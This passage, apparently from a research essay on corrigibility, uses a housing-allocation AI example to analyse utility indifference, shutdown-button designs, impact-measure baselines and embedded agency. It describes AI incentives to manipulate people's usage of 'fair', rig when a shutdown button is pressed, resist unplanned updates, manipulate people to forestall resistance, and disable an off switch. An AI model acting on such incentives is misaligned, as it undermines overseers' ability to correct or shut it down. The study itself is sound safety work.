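The office could fix the subtracted amount at 9 in advance. Throwing out the records would then leave the AI with 2 − 9 + 4.01 = −2.99 after a switch, so it would have a reason to keep them. But if the AI found a free way to score 12 by waiting time, a switch would be worth 12 − 9 + 4 = 7, compared with 4 for no switch, and the AI would again have a reason to campaign for one. Recalculating the amount at the switch removes that reason.

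### Infinite improbability drives

An agent that judges its actions by what happens if nobody presses the button can raise its expected score by controlling when the button is pressed. In the *Corrigibility* paper's example, the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. Instead, it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the correction gives the AI 10 after tails as well.

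Fallenstein discussed this problem in 2014 under the name *infinite improbability drive*. The coin is as likely to land tails as before, but the AI acts as if it could make good luck happen by arranging a shutdown after bad luck. It would do the same with a lottery ticket, because the odds don't matter. It would also have a reason to remove anything that led to a shutdown after *good* news, and so to change people who tended to shut it down whenever it was doing very well by its own flawed goal.

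This brings back the motive that compensation was supposed to remove. Suppose the housing AI has a one-in-ten chance of winning a grant, which would raise its score by need from 4 to 14. If it doesn't interfere, its expected score is 5. Suppose residents will keep "by need" unless the AI campaigns for a new meaning, and that a campaign is free and always works. If the AI campaigns only when it fails to get the grant, residents keep "by need" only when it wins the grant. Its expected score given that residents keep "by need" is then 14, and a correction of the kind in the *Corrigibility* paper gives it 14 whether or not they switch. The AI can therefore raise its expected score from 5 to 14 by planning to talk residents into a new meaning whenever it fails to get the grant, which happens nine times out of ten.

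Armstrong's random event prevents this trick. The correction is what the AI would have scored if the signal had gone out and the random process had blocked it. By then the grant is already lost, so the AI gets 4 after a switch and its overall expected score stays at 5. The protection holds only if the AI can't influence the random process. If it could arrange for the signal to be blocked exactly when it had won the grant, the trick would work again.

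Another design leaves the utilities alone and holds their weights constant. In Arbital's article, the AI gives a weight of 0.75 to its normal goal and 0.25 to its shutdown goal, however likely the shutdown button is to be pressed. If an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, the AI can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then behaves as though this had cut the chance of an impact to 25 per cent.

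Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered making the weight match the true chance of a press. The AI would look for an action that is still best at the chance of a press it produces. In the asteroid case there may be no such action. If the AI assumes a 10 per cent chance of a press, pressing the button only if the asteroid hits looks best, but this raises the chance to 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, pressing the button only if the asteroid misses looks better, but this lowers the chance to 1 per cent, and the AI has to start again.

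### Planning for the signal that fails

Armstrong's version has its own problem, because the AI plans as though the signal will be blocked, even though it knows this almost never happens. It would accept a bet that paid the housing fund £1 if the signal was blocked and cost the entire fund if it got through. The £1 counts because it is paid in the only case the AI plans for, and the formula compensates the AI for the loss of the fund.

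The post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* analyses a related design, in which a hidden mechanism has a tiny chance of holding the button up and an equally tiny chance of pushing it down. The AI's score counts only in those two cases. Since physical force doesn't change the button's position in either case, the AI has no reason to press it or guard it. But the AI accepts bad bets, for the same reason as the housing AI.

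The post's other, more worrying problem is that if people press the button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the AI some other way, perhaps with bombs. The AI plans for this rare case, so it has a reason to prevent such resistance beforehand, for example by manipulating people psychologically. Telling people not to resist if the button fails might remove that reason, but the post describes this as brittle and unrealistic. Similarly, if residents voted for a new meaning of "fair" and saw the housing AI ignore it, they would presumably complain, and the AI would have a reason to make their complaints less likely to succeed.

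*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes one attempt to avoid both problems. In its example, people are equally likely to choose goal u or goal v, and the AI has a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can raise the chosen goal's value to 1. If it loses, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. Under a simple form of indifference, the AI does best by making people choose u exactly when the ticket wins, which gives an expected utility of 1.

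*Stratified indifference* instead sorts the possible cases by the goal people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action, and scores each case by that goal. The AI's expected score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325 if it doesn't interfere, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it ties people's choice to the ticket. Interfering lowers the score because, when people would have chosen v and the ticket wins, the AI spends the winnings on u.

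This design needs no rare event, but the AI now works towards what people *would* have chosen, much as under a counterfactual definition. The post concedes that such an AI has no particular incentive to preserve the mechanism through which people choose, and that it might rewrite itself into something else. One reader suggested that the AI would sometimes ignore a real shutdown signal. For the housing office, the design gives up the main advantage of compensation, that the residents' actual answer counted.

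### Keeping a small share of the new goal

The AI also has no reason to protect the correction, so Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested subtracting only (1 − ε) times the expected score under the new goal. The remaining ε share gives the AI some reason to protect the correction and to look after its records and server.

With ε at 1 per cent, the housing AI expects 4 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 4.018 if it leaves everything alone. Wiping the server would give it 4.01, and throwing out the records would give it 4.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 4.014. It now does neither, but an extra 0.02 from either action would be enough to make it take that action.

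A larger share would protect them better, but it also makes a switch more attractive. Once ε is above about 8.5 per cent, the AI gains more from the original campaign than the 0.5 it gives up to run it. At that level, the chance to receive an update is worth only about 0.15 to the AI, so in this example the office can't get it to give up more than that to keep the channel open without also giving it a reason to campaign. If the AI had to give up less to campaign, this limit would be lower.

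### Updates that nobody specified

A compensated AI still resists any change that its designers haven't designated as an update signal, for the reason Soares and colleagues give for ordinary agents. It judges a change by its present goal, which will usually be achieved less fully if the AI stops pursuing it. Knowing that its programmers meant something else doesn't make it accept the change, because it isn't trying to do what they meant.

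Suppose the office has made the December survey the only update signal, and in June a group of disabled residents shows that everyone has been ignoring wheelchair access. The office wants to change the AI's goal at once. By the AI's present standard, an allocation that follows another meaning could be worth 0 instead of 4, and no correction makes up the difference. The AI would therefore give up almost 4 to prevent the change.

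*Corrigibility* gives a harsher example, in which programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI accepts corrections about how to satisfy people, such as whether opiates or stimulants work better, but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal. It therefore resists being switched off when the programmers want it to stop drugging people.

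A broader trigger, such as "any change in what most residents mean", would cover the June case, but it would also cover the effects of a month of misleading advertisements. Whatever compensation is chosen, somebody still has to decide which changes in usage are corrections and which are damage. That decision depends partly on which kinds of influence are worth keeping.

### Designs that do without the correction

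Several later proposals try to get an AI to accept changes without balancing one utility function against another. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* aims to describe an agent that responds to its shutdown button without manipulating it, and that wants any helpers it creates, and any agents they create, to do the same. The agent consists of two subagents, one that plans as though the button will certainly be pressed and one that plans as though it certainly won't be.

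One subagent always plans for a shutdown, so machines that ignored the button would count against a plan from the start. The correction in the *Corrigibility* paper would have compensated for that loss. But each subagent treats the state of the button as settled whatever anyone does, so neither has a reason to help people reach it, and their access to the button is still unprotected. The agent also can't sensibly estimate how likely a press is, since one subagent would put the chance at 1 and the other at 0.

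Hudson's transformed goal from 2025, which adds a small bonus for accepting updates, has no cancelling term for the AI to delete. The bonus would also protect the survey server if losing the server meant losing the bonus. But the main part of the reward is still a forecast of the original goal. A campaign that added 0.1 as measured by that goal would raise the housing AI's reward from 4.1 to 4.2, so the AI would still change usage as a by-product. Likewise, throwing out the waiting-time records for a gain of 0.01 would raise the reward from 4.1 to 4.11.

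Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers a good year to a bad year, but has no preference between a year and a decade. Thornley proves that this, together with some other conditions, makes the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Thornley argues that such an agent would let people shut it down and still be useful.

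This agent also has no correction to delete. The housing office could shut such an agent down whenever residents changed the meaning of "fair" and start another with the new meaning. The office would no longer have to list in advance which changes counted as updates, because it could shut the AI down for any reason, including the wheelchair users' complaint in June. While running, the AI might still influence what residents meant by "fair", since a campaign that improved its allocation in a year of any given length would be worth running, whatever its effect on their usage.

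## Choosing the baseline: lessons from impact measures

The housing office still has to decide what to compare the AI's behaviour with. A counterfactual definition needs a default policy, and a penalty for shifting usage needs a point from which to measure the shift. Both require a *baseline*, the imagined course of events that designers compare with the actual one. Researchers have examined the choice of baseline most closely in work on impact measures, which penalise agents for side effects such as breaking a vase, and much of what they learned also applies to changes in word usage.

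That work concerns *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for moving the world away from a baseline. Designers want such a penalty because they can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to get from one place to another as fast as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. At each step, the agent receives

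r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state at the same moment, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β weights the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks round the vase because the detour takes only a little longer. An agent whose task is to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because it would otherwise lose the whole reward.

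### Five baselines

Researchers have used or discussed five baselines:

- *Starting state:* the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Never deployed:* the world as it would be now if nobody had switched the agent on.
- *Deployed but inactive:* the world as it would be now if the agent had been present from the start but had done nothing.
- *Inactive for the last step:* the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it really did except its most recent action.
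- *Inactive from now on:* the future as it will be if the agent stops acting at this moment.

The starting state is the easiest baseline to use because it needs no forecasting. But *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a set of simulated environments for testing side effects, points out that this baseline counts every natural change as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent penalized for this loss takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. The researchers call this *interference*.

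An agent with a "never deployed" or "deployed but inactive" baseline leaves the customer alone, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) defines "never deployed" precisely by giving the AI's activation signal a very small chance of failing. The baseline is then the range of worlds to expect if the signal fails. Armstrong's compensation formula defined a blocked update in the same way.

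Both of these baselines can lead to *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes the good it was supposed to do. In another of Krakovna's examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent still receives a penalty after collecting the reward, for as long as the vase is intact. It can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing a change long afterwards may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on the change.

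With the last-step baseline, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. It incurs a penalty once for taking the vase off the belt, when it collects the reward. After that, the baseline includes an intact vase.

### Effects that appear later

The last-step baseline works badly for delayed consequences. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, a single step of inaction would no longer save it, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the agent is never penalized.

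Researchers usually address this with *inaction rollouts*, which are forecasts of what will happen if the agent takes no further action. The agent compares a forecast that starts after its action with one that starts from the baseline, and the vase breaks only in the first. This makes the last-step baseline similar to "inactive from now on", since both compare futures.

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), showed in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that, even with these forecasts, an agent may have no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has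 no reason to go back and close the door. In a second example, an agent accelerates along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian. It is penalized for the predicted collision as it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking would probably incur a further penalty.

If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing from the start, the vase is intact and the pedestrian is alive. The agent then has a reason to close the door and to stop at the light. This is also offsetting, but the agent is undoing something that was only a means to its task. Krakovna came to prefer this baseline, and proposed using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. If the agent earned a reward for every moment the vase was off the belt, it would leave it off.

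In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) doubt that this is enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may be large enough to make the agent overlook other harm. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

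They also criticise forecasts that assume the agent will do nothing after its next action. If an agent is considering a jump, such a forecast leaves out the landing. The housing AI would have the same problem if it planned to present the case for need one week and the case for waiting time the next. A forecast in which it stopped after the first week would make a balanced debate look like a one-sided campaign.

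### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car has no impact compared with a crash, so the agent wouldn't be penalized for it. Following the road would be a better default, but they found it hard to define such a default that also works for other tasks.

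The problem is worst for baselines that start from the present moment, because the car is already moving. Lindner and colleagues point out that it can also affect a baseline that starts at the beginning of the agent's task, if the agent took over from a human driver on a motorway. They conclude that designing a safe default for tasks that need continuous control remains unsolved.

A different failure occurs in chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances grow and almost anything the agent does leads to a world very unlike the baseline, perhaps with different weather. If β is large, the agent does nothing, and if β is small, it may do serious damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish damage from harmless chaotic changes. The problem is worse for a more capable agent, which can foresee more of the differences.

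*SafeLife 1.0* therefore runs the environment many times with the agent and many times without it, and measures the difference between the two distributions of outcomes. This takes a lot of computation, so it makes most sense at the end of an episode.

### The gridworld comparison

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in an experiment, publishing successive versions in 2018 and 2019. Agents learned by trial and error on three small grids. One contained the sushi belt, another the vase, and the third a box that blocked the way to the goal. An agent taking the shortest route pushed the box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, while an agent taking a slightly longer route pushed it to one side.

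The researchers combined three baselines (starting state, inactive from the start, and inactive for the last step with forecasts) with three measures of distance:

- *Unreachability* is the difficulty of getting from the current state to the baseline state.
- *Relative reachability* is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach any state, compared with the baseline.
- *Attainable utility* is the average change in how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.

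They also varied whether the measures were discounted. A *discounted* measure counts a state as harder to reach if it takes longer to get there, while an undiscounted one depends only on whether the agent can get there at all. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they also varied whether the measure counts only losses or changes in both directions.

Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring after the first 9,000. The researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on what the designers really wanted, a score the agent never saw. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

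| | Starting state | Inactive from the start | Inactive for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Only unreachability passed | All passed | All passed |
| Vase | All passed | Only undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted relative reachability (losses only) clearly passed | All passed |
| Box | Relative reachability and attainable utility passed | Relative reachability and attainable utility passed | Relative reachability and attainable utility passed |

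On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi grid and 0.98 on the vase grid. The penalties therefore caused most of the interference and all of the offsetting. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent could never return to the starting state. It received the maximum penalty whatever it did, so it gained nothing by taking the sushi.

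Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the last-step baseline. With the "inactive from the start" baseline, the only measure that passed all three was undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses. It passed the vase test because the agent could put the vase back at any time, so taking it off the belt brought no penalty and left nothing to offset. But in a fourth grid, where the agent could disable its own off switch, an agent with this combination did so. The researchers had no results for the last-step baseline on that grid.

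These were toy environments, and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. A housing office would have no such model of its residents. Still, the experiment shows that changing only the baseline can turn a harmless agent into one that takes a customer's food.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues favoured the last-step baseline in 2019, but in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) they prefer to run the default policy from the beginning, because of the open-door example. They tested this with an agent that earned an extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks. The agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. With the baseline, it also avoided breaking the vase or trapping the box.

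Other researchers still use the last-step baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because an agent is then penalized only once for each action and not for inaction.

### Penalties and definitions

An impact penalty rewards an agent for restoring the baseline world, but a definition only refers to that world. This difference determines which of the failures also affect value terms.

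Suppose the housing AI has a counterfactual definition of "fair" and finds flats for several wheelchair users. Their neighbours get to know them and start to count wheelchair access as part of fairness. The share of residents who use the word this way is then 30 percentage points higher than it would have been without the AI. The AI gains nothing by talking the neighbours out of their new view, because its goal depends on what they would have meant by "fair" if they had never met the wheelchair users.

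Now suppose the office also deducts 0.002 for every point of difference between actual and counterfactual usage, the rate suggested earlier for discouraging campaigns. The AI loses 0.06 if the neighbours keep their new view, so it would give up almost that much to change their minds back. This is the same offsetting as in the example of the vase on the belt. It occurs with value terms only if the AI is also rewarded for agreement between actual and counterfactual usage.

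An office could easily create such a reward by accident while trying to prevent manipulation. It might pay its contractor more the closer the December survey came to a forecast of what residents would have said without the AI. The contractor would then have a reason to reverse any change of opinion that resulted from housing people well.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) define interference formally. They remove the reward for the task and ask whether any policy then earns more than the default. If one does, the agent has an interference incentive.

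The office can apply this test to a penalty for moving usage away from its starting state. Suppose a newspaper series about homeless families would shift usage by 30 points without the AI's help. Even with the flats removed from its score, the AI would avoid a penalty of 0.06 by keeping the series out of the paper, so it has an incentive to interfere. If the office had defined "fair" by starting usage and applied no penalty, the AI would have no incentive to influence whether anyone read the series.

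An AI that gains nothing by restoring the baseline world also has no reason to repair damage. If its queue app has made residents fonder of queues, a counterfactual definition gives it no reason to take the app down, though an agreement penalty measured from an inactive start would give it a reason to do so.

To separate good offsetting from bad, Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers draw a diagram of causes and effects and forbid the agent to undo anything that results from completing its task. The AI would have to leave the neighbours' new view alone, because it results from the allocation, but could try to reverse the fondness for queues, which comes from the app. However, reversing an opinion usually takes another campaign, which is not harmless in the way that closing a door is. Withdrawing the app might be acceptable where leaflets against queues would not be.

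A bad default also does more harm in a definition than in a penalty. In the 2020 paper, the default represents what would happen anyway and doesn't have to be safe or effective. If something terrible happens in the default world, the agent just isn't to blame for it. Lindner and colleagues want the default to be a safe policy. Neither requirement is enough for a value term, because the AI pursues whatever "fair" means in the default world. Suppose that in the default world, a property developer's advertisements persuade residents that fairness means selling flats to the highest bidder. An AI with an impact penalty would just not count the advertisements as its own effect, but an AI with a counterfactual definition would start selling flats to the highest bidder.

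### Natural drift and the moving anchor

Like the early survey, a definition based on the starting state does not account for natural drift, so its error grows with time. If residents' usage would have changed by one point a month without the AI, the definition is 24 points out of date after two years.

A last-step definition has the opposite problem. Suppose 20 per cent of residents mean "by waiting time" when the AI starts, and there is no natural drift. Each week the AI raises this share by one point. After 50 weeks it has reached 70 per cent. The office now works out what residents would mean under each baseline, assuming for the moment that the AI's mere presence has no effect:

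| Baseline | Share who would mean "by waiting time" | Movement since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 20% | 0 points |
| Never deployed, or deployed but inactive | 20% | 0 points |
| Inactive for the last week | 69% | 49 points |
| Inactive from now on | 70% | 50 points |

The last-step baseline removes only the influence of the fiftieth week. The other 49 points stay in the baseline, which was supposed to keep the meaning fixed. If the majority decides what "fair" means, the AI can now score 9 by using waiting time instead of 4 by using need, so it has a reason to campaign slowly. The "inactive from now on" baseline is even worse, since it treats everything the AI has already done as given.

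A last-step *penalty* wouldn't fail in this way, because the weekly penalties accumulate. At 0.002 per point, 50 shifts of one point add up to a penalty of 0.1, the same as for a single shift of 50 points. A definition has no running total and uses only the latest anchor, regardless of how the anchor got there. This may be why the last-step baseline did so well in the gridworlds but would do so badly here.

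A penalty whose baseline starts from the beginning can count the same action many times. If the AI shifts usage by one point in the first week and then stops, and the office measures the gap every week, the AI is penalized 0.002 fifty times for one action. The 2025 paper on self-imagination gives this kind of accumulation as a reason to start the baseline from the last step instead. The objection doesn't apply to a definition, because a definition imposes no penalties.

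Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited period and compares it with inaction over the same period. This would allow some short-term offsetting, such as closing the door, without encouraging the agent to reverse changes from years ago. But if a definition restarted every 13 weeks, the anchor would still move, only more slowly. In the fiftieth week, the latest period would have begun after week 39, so the anchor would have moved 39 points.

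Krakovna's post suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a reward for its task. The housing AI's baseline would then restart after each round of allocations, which would give the AI a reason to influence residents before one round to benefit in the next.

In a comment on the same post, Armstrong objected that penalties with a last-step baseline are inconsistent over time. An agent planning in January may disapprove of the baseline it will use in December. The corresponding problem for a definition is that the AI knows in January that its December goal will depend on what it does in between.

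### An AI that is present but silent

Papers on impact measures often treat "never deployed" and "deployed but inactive" as the same baseline. The two can differ when people are present, because people, unlike vases, react to a robot standing in the corner. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment.

Suppose the office announces that an AI will allocate the flats. Some residents assume that a computer can count years on a list but can't judge who needs a home, so they begin to think of fairness as something that can be counted. Without the AI, 80 per cent of residents would have used "fair" to mean "by need". With the AI deployed, only 70 per cent do, even if it never communicates with them. A "deployed but inactive" definition would treat this ten-point shift as part of the residents' own view, while a "never deployed" definition would exclude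 it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds this distinction into its mathematics. The reference value that separates helpful agents from harmful ones is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The model has one set of transition probabilities for each action the agent can take, and a further set for the world without the agent. The agent's absence is therefore different from every action it can take, including staying where it is.

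In their example, the state of the world is a position on a grid with 48 squares on each side, and people want it close to one particular square. Without an agent, people move it a step closer most of the time. This gives the world without an agent a value of about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the position at deployment and 3.7 from what people do afterwards. An agent that was deployed but always stayed put would get only the 4.1, since in this model nobody else moves the position once an agent is in charge. The example shows how much the two baselines can differ when an agent takes over a job that people were doing. The authors built the improvement over time into the example, so the numbers don't measure how much people would improve a real town.

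The housing AI takes over such a job. If it were deployed and did nothing, the flats would stand empty all year, because the clerks who used to allocate them would have moved to other work. By December, residents might say that anyone who got the flats occupied was acting fairly. Doing nothing here is like letting go of the steering wheel. The default used so far, "run no campaign", avoids this problem because the AI still does its ordinary work, just as "follow the road" would keep the car steering. The office needs a default only for this job, not one that works for every task.

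But a default that includes the AI's ordinary work also includes that work's influence on residents. After a few years, they would have learned what "fair" means partly from the AI's allocations, and this would still count as their uninfluenced usage. Marklund and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that could help. Its reference point is an agent that hands every decision to a human. For the housing office, this would mean imagining that clerks had gone on allocating the flats. Residents in that imagined world would still know about the AI, but they would not have lived with its decisions.

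In the comments on Krakovna's post, Alex Turner suggested training a less capable policy to represent what should normally happen, instead of using complete inaction. Such a policy would keep the flats occupied, but its allocations could also influence residents.

### Chance events in the imagined year

Chaos in the environment makes it hard to know what residents would have meant, but a definition doesn't discourage the AI from acting there, since it carries no penalty for being far from the baseline. Chance conversations might decide which resident changes their mind first, but the overall share in a survey should be less sensitive to them than any one person's answer. Lindner and colleagues recount similar advice from Armstrong and Levinstein, who warn against describing the world in too much detail. A coarser measure wouldn't help near a tipping point, as with the lottery forecast that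 moved support to either 30 or 70 per cent.

The office also has to decide how to treat chance events that happened. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. They want the agent not to interfere with the person in those cases, and not to break the vase in the other 90 per cent. A baseline that averages over the possibilities can't produce both behaviours. The baseline would have to hold the actual outcome of the chance event fixed, and they don't know how to arrange this outside a simulation.

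For a value term, the chance event might be an editor's decision. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the newspaper runs its series about homeless families. Residents will use the term to mean "by need" if the series runs and "by waiting time" if it doesn't. If the series runs and the whole town reads it, an AI that averages over all the ways the year could have gone still gives "by need" a weight of 0.1, while an AI that keeps the editor's actual decision gives it a weight of 1.

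The second answer seems clearly better, provided the AI had no influence on the editor. The formula for counterfactual definitions allows either answer, depending on whether designers treat the editor's decision as chance within one environment or as a difference between two environments. SafeLife's method of comparing whole distributions suits a test of side effects, which judges an agent's influence in general, but a definition has to capture what these particular residents would have meant this year.

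### Who fixes the default, and when

Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default to later work. Several papers from 2026 have to make that choice, and Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is the most explicit about who makes it. Chen proposes a form of insurance that charges an AI agent before each action with outside consequences. The charge is the risk of loss if the agent goes ahead, minus the risk if it takes a "safe default" instead. The safe default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the safe default for paying an invoice is to draft the payment and ask for approval.

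A contract fixes these defaults in advance. If the operator could choose a default after seeing the charge, it would pick the one that made the charge smallest.

The same thing could happen with the meaning of "fair". Suppose the contractor that runs the housing AI earns more when the AI scores well. The contractor can choose between two reasonable defaults, running no campaign or sending out the usual yearly newsletter, which lists everyone's place in the queue. It first finds out what residents would have meant by "fair" in each case. If they would have meant "by need" without the newsletter and "by waiting time" with it, the contractor chooses the newsletter, and the AI scores 9 instead of 4. The contractor has then picked the meaning that is easier to satisfy, even though the AI hasn't influenced any residents.

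Even with the default fixed, Chen stresses that the charge has no single correct value. It also depends on what the agent would do after the default action, how the insurer measures risk, which actions it groups together, and which models of the environment it accepts. The office would also have to decide how the imagined year continues, how to count usage in it, and whose model of the residents to use. If the AI supplied that model, its mistaken beliefs about the residents would make its goal wrong too.

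Chen also uses two reference points that the impact literature often merges. A *null action* is doing nothing, and Chen compares actions with it to decide which have outside consequences. A *safe default* has the same purpose as the intended action but commits the agent to as little as possible. For the housing AI, the null action leaves the flats empty, while a safe default would be to draft an allocation for a clerk to approve. The safe default is a much better guide to what residents would have meant in an ordinary year.

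*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lets designers assign a baseline action to every situation, such as doing nothing, deferring to someone else, or taking whichever action does the least harm by some known measure. The last option works for the paper's purpose, which is to penalise actions that worry a group of overseers. It would be circular for an AI whose value term is "harm", because choosing the baseline would require a definition of harm that itself depends on the baseline.

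The office should settle all of this before it switches the AI on. If residents could later vote to change the default, the AI would again have an incentive to influence them, this time by campaigning about the default instead of about fairness. Settling everything in advance does make mistakes hard to correct later, as with any uninfluenceable learning process.

The contract also has to fix the date from which the imagined year begins. Chen's charges depend on an agent's cumulative exposure, so splitting a large action into many small ones doesn't make it cheaper:

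Σ [Φ(E_{t+1}) − Φ(E_t)] = Φ(E_T) − Φ(E_0)

E_t is the total exposure up to time t, and Φ converts exposure into a penalty. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first and last. An AI that moved usage by one point a week for 50 weeks would therefore receive the same total penalty as one that moved it by 50 points at once.

Chen warns that this protection fails if the operator can reset the total, for example by opening a new session or acting through a proxy. A housing office might do this unintentionally each time it replaced its AI with a newer version. If "had the AI not acted" referred only to the newest version, the baseline would include every change that earlier versions had made to residents' usage, and the anchor would move once a year instead of once a week. To prevent this, the contract would have to treat all the versions as one AI and keep the original starting date.

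## What "had the AI not acted" means for an agent inside the world

A contract can fix the default policy and the date when the imagined year begins, but somebody still has to work out what would have happened in that year. The formula for counterfactual definitions does this by replacing the AI's policy with the default one and leaving the environment unchanged. That is easy if the AI and its environment are separate. But a real housing AI is a program on a computer in the town, and people and other machines there can copy it or predict what it will do.

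*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, so the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. For him, "if I hadn't pressed the button" means running the same function on a different input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is a fact about that world, and she will take only one action, so it isn't clear what it means to say that another would have turned out worse.

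Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known theory of ideal AI agents, describes an agent like Alexei. It considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the most direct fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. They proved that for some sequences of actions this agent fails to learn even an environment whose reward equals the last action. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they sum to one solves the problem for environments without randomness. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

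### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can reason about its own program may know in advance what it will do, and this makes the alternatives hard to evaluate. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It works like this:

1. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y".
2. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5.
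3. If it finds none in the time allowed, it takes the 10.

The agent gets exactly what it takes, so it should take the 10. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent takes the 5. To see why, let P be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0".

Suppose P has a proof. The agent then finds it and takes the 5. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if P has a proof, P is true. This is provable in the agent's own logic, since it follows from the programs for the agent and the world.

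A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 does the rest. Writing □P for "P has a proof", it is

□(□P → P) → □P

If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. So the agent finds a proof of P and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. Every step is valid, so rechecking it reveals no error, and the agent never takes the 10, so it never learns what it would have gotten by doing so.

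A counterfactual definition can fail in the same way. If the housing AI can prove that it will run its campaign, it can also prove both "if I run no campaign, residents will mean 'by waiting time'" and "if I run no campaign, residents will mean 'by need'". If sentences like these determine the meaning of "fair", the AI can prove the reading that scores 9 as easily as the one that scores 4.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how designers could cause this by accident. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to.) Suppose the better action's payoff depends on a long calculation. An ordinary proof has to work through the calculation but a spurious proof can skip it, so a program that looks for short proofs first may find the spurious one.

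The problem remains when computing power is limited. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and speed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Löb's theorem to settle several open problems about programs that search for proofs about one another, and refutes an example from earlier work. The proof checker Lean has verified all of the 2026 paper's results.

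The problem doesn't depend on proofs either. The agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* takes its expectations from a simulated market in which traders bet on mathematical claims. A rich trader can bet that the 10 would pay badly if the agent took it. If this leads the agent to take the 5, the bet is void, so the trader loses nothing and can bet the same way next time.

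### Three ways to evaluate the phrase

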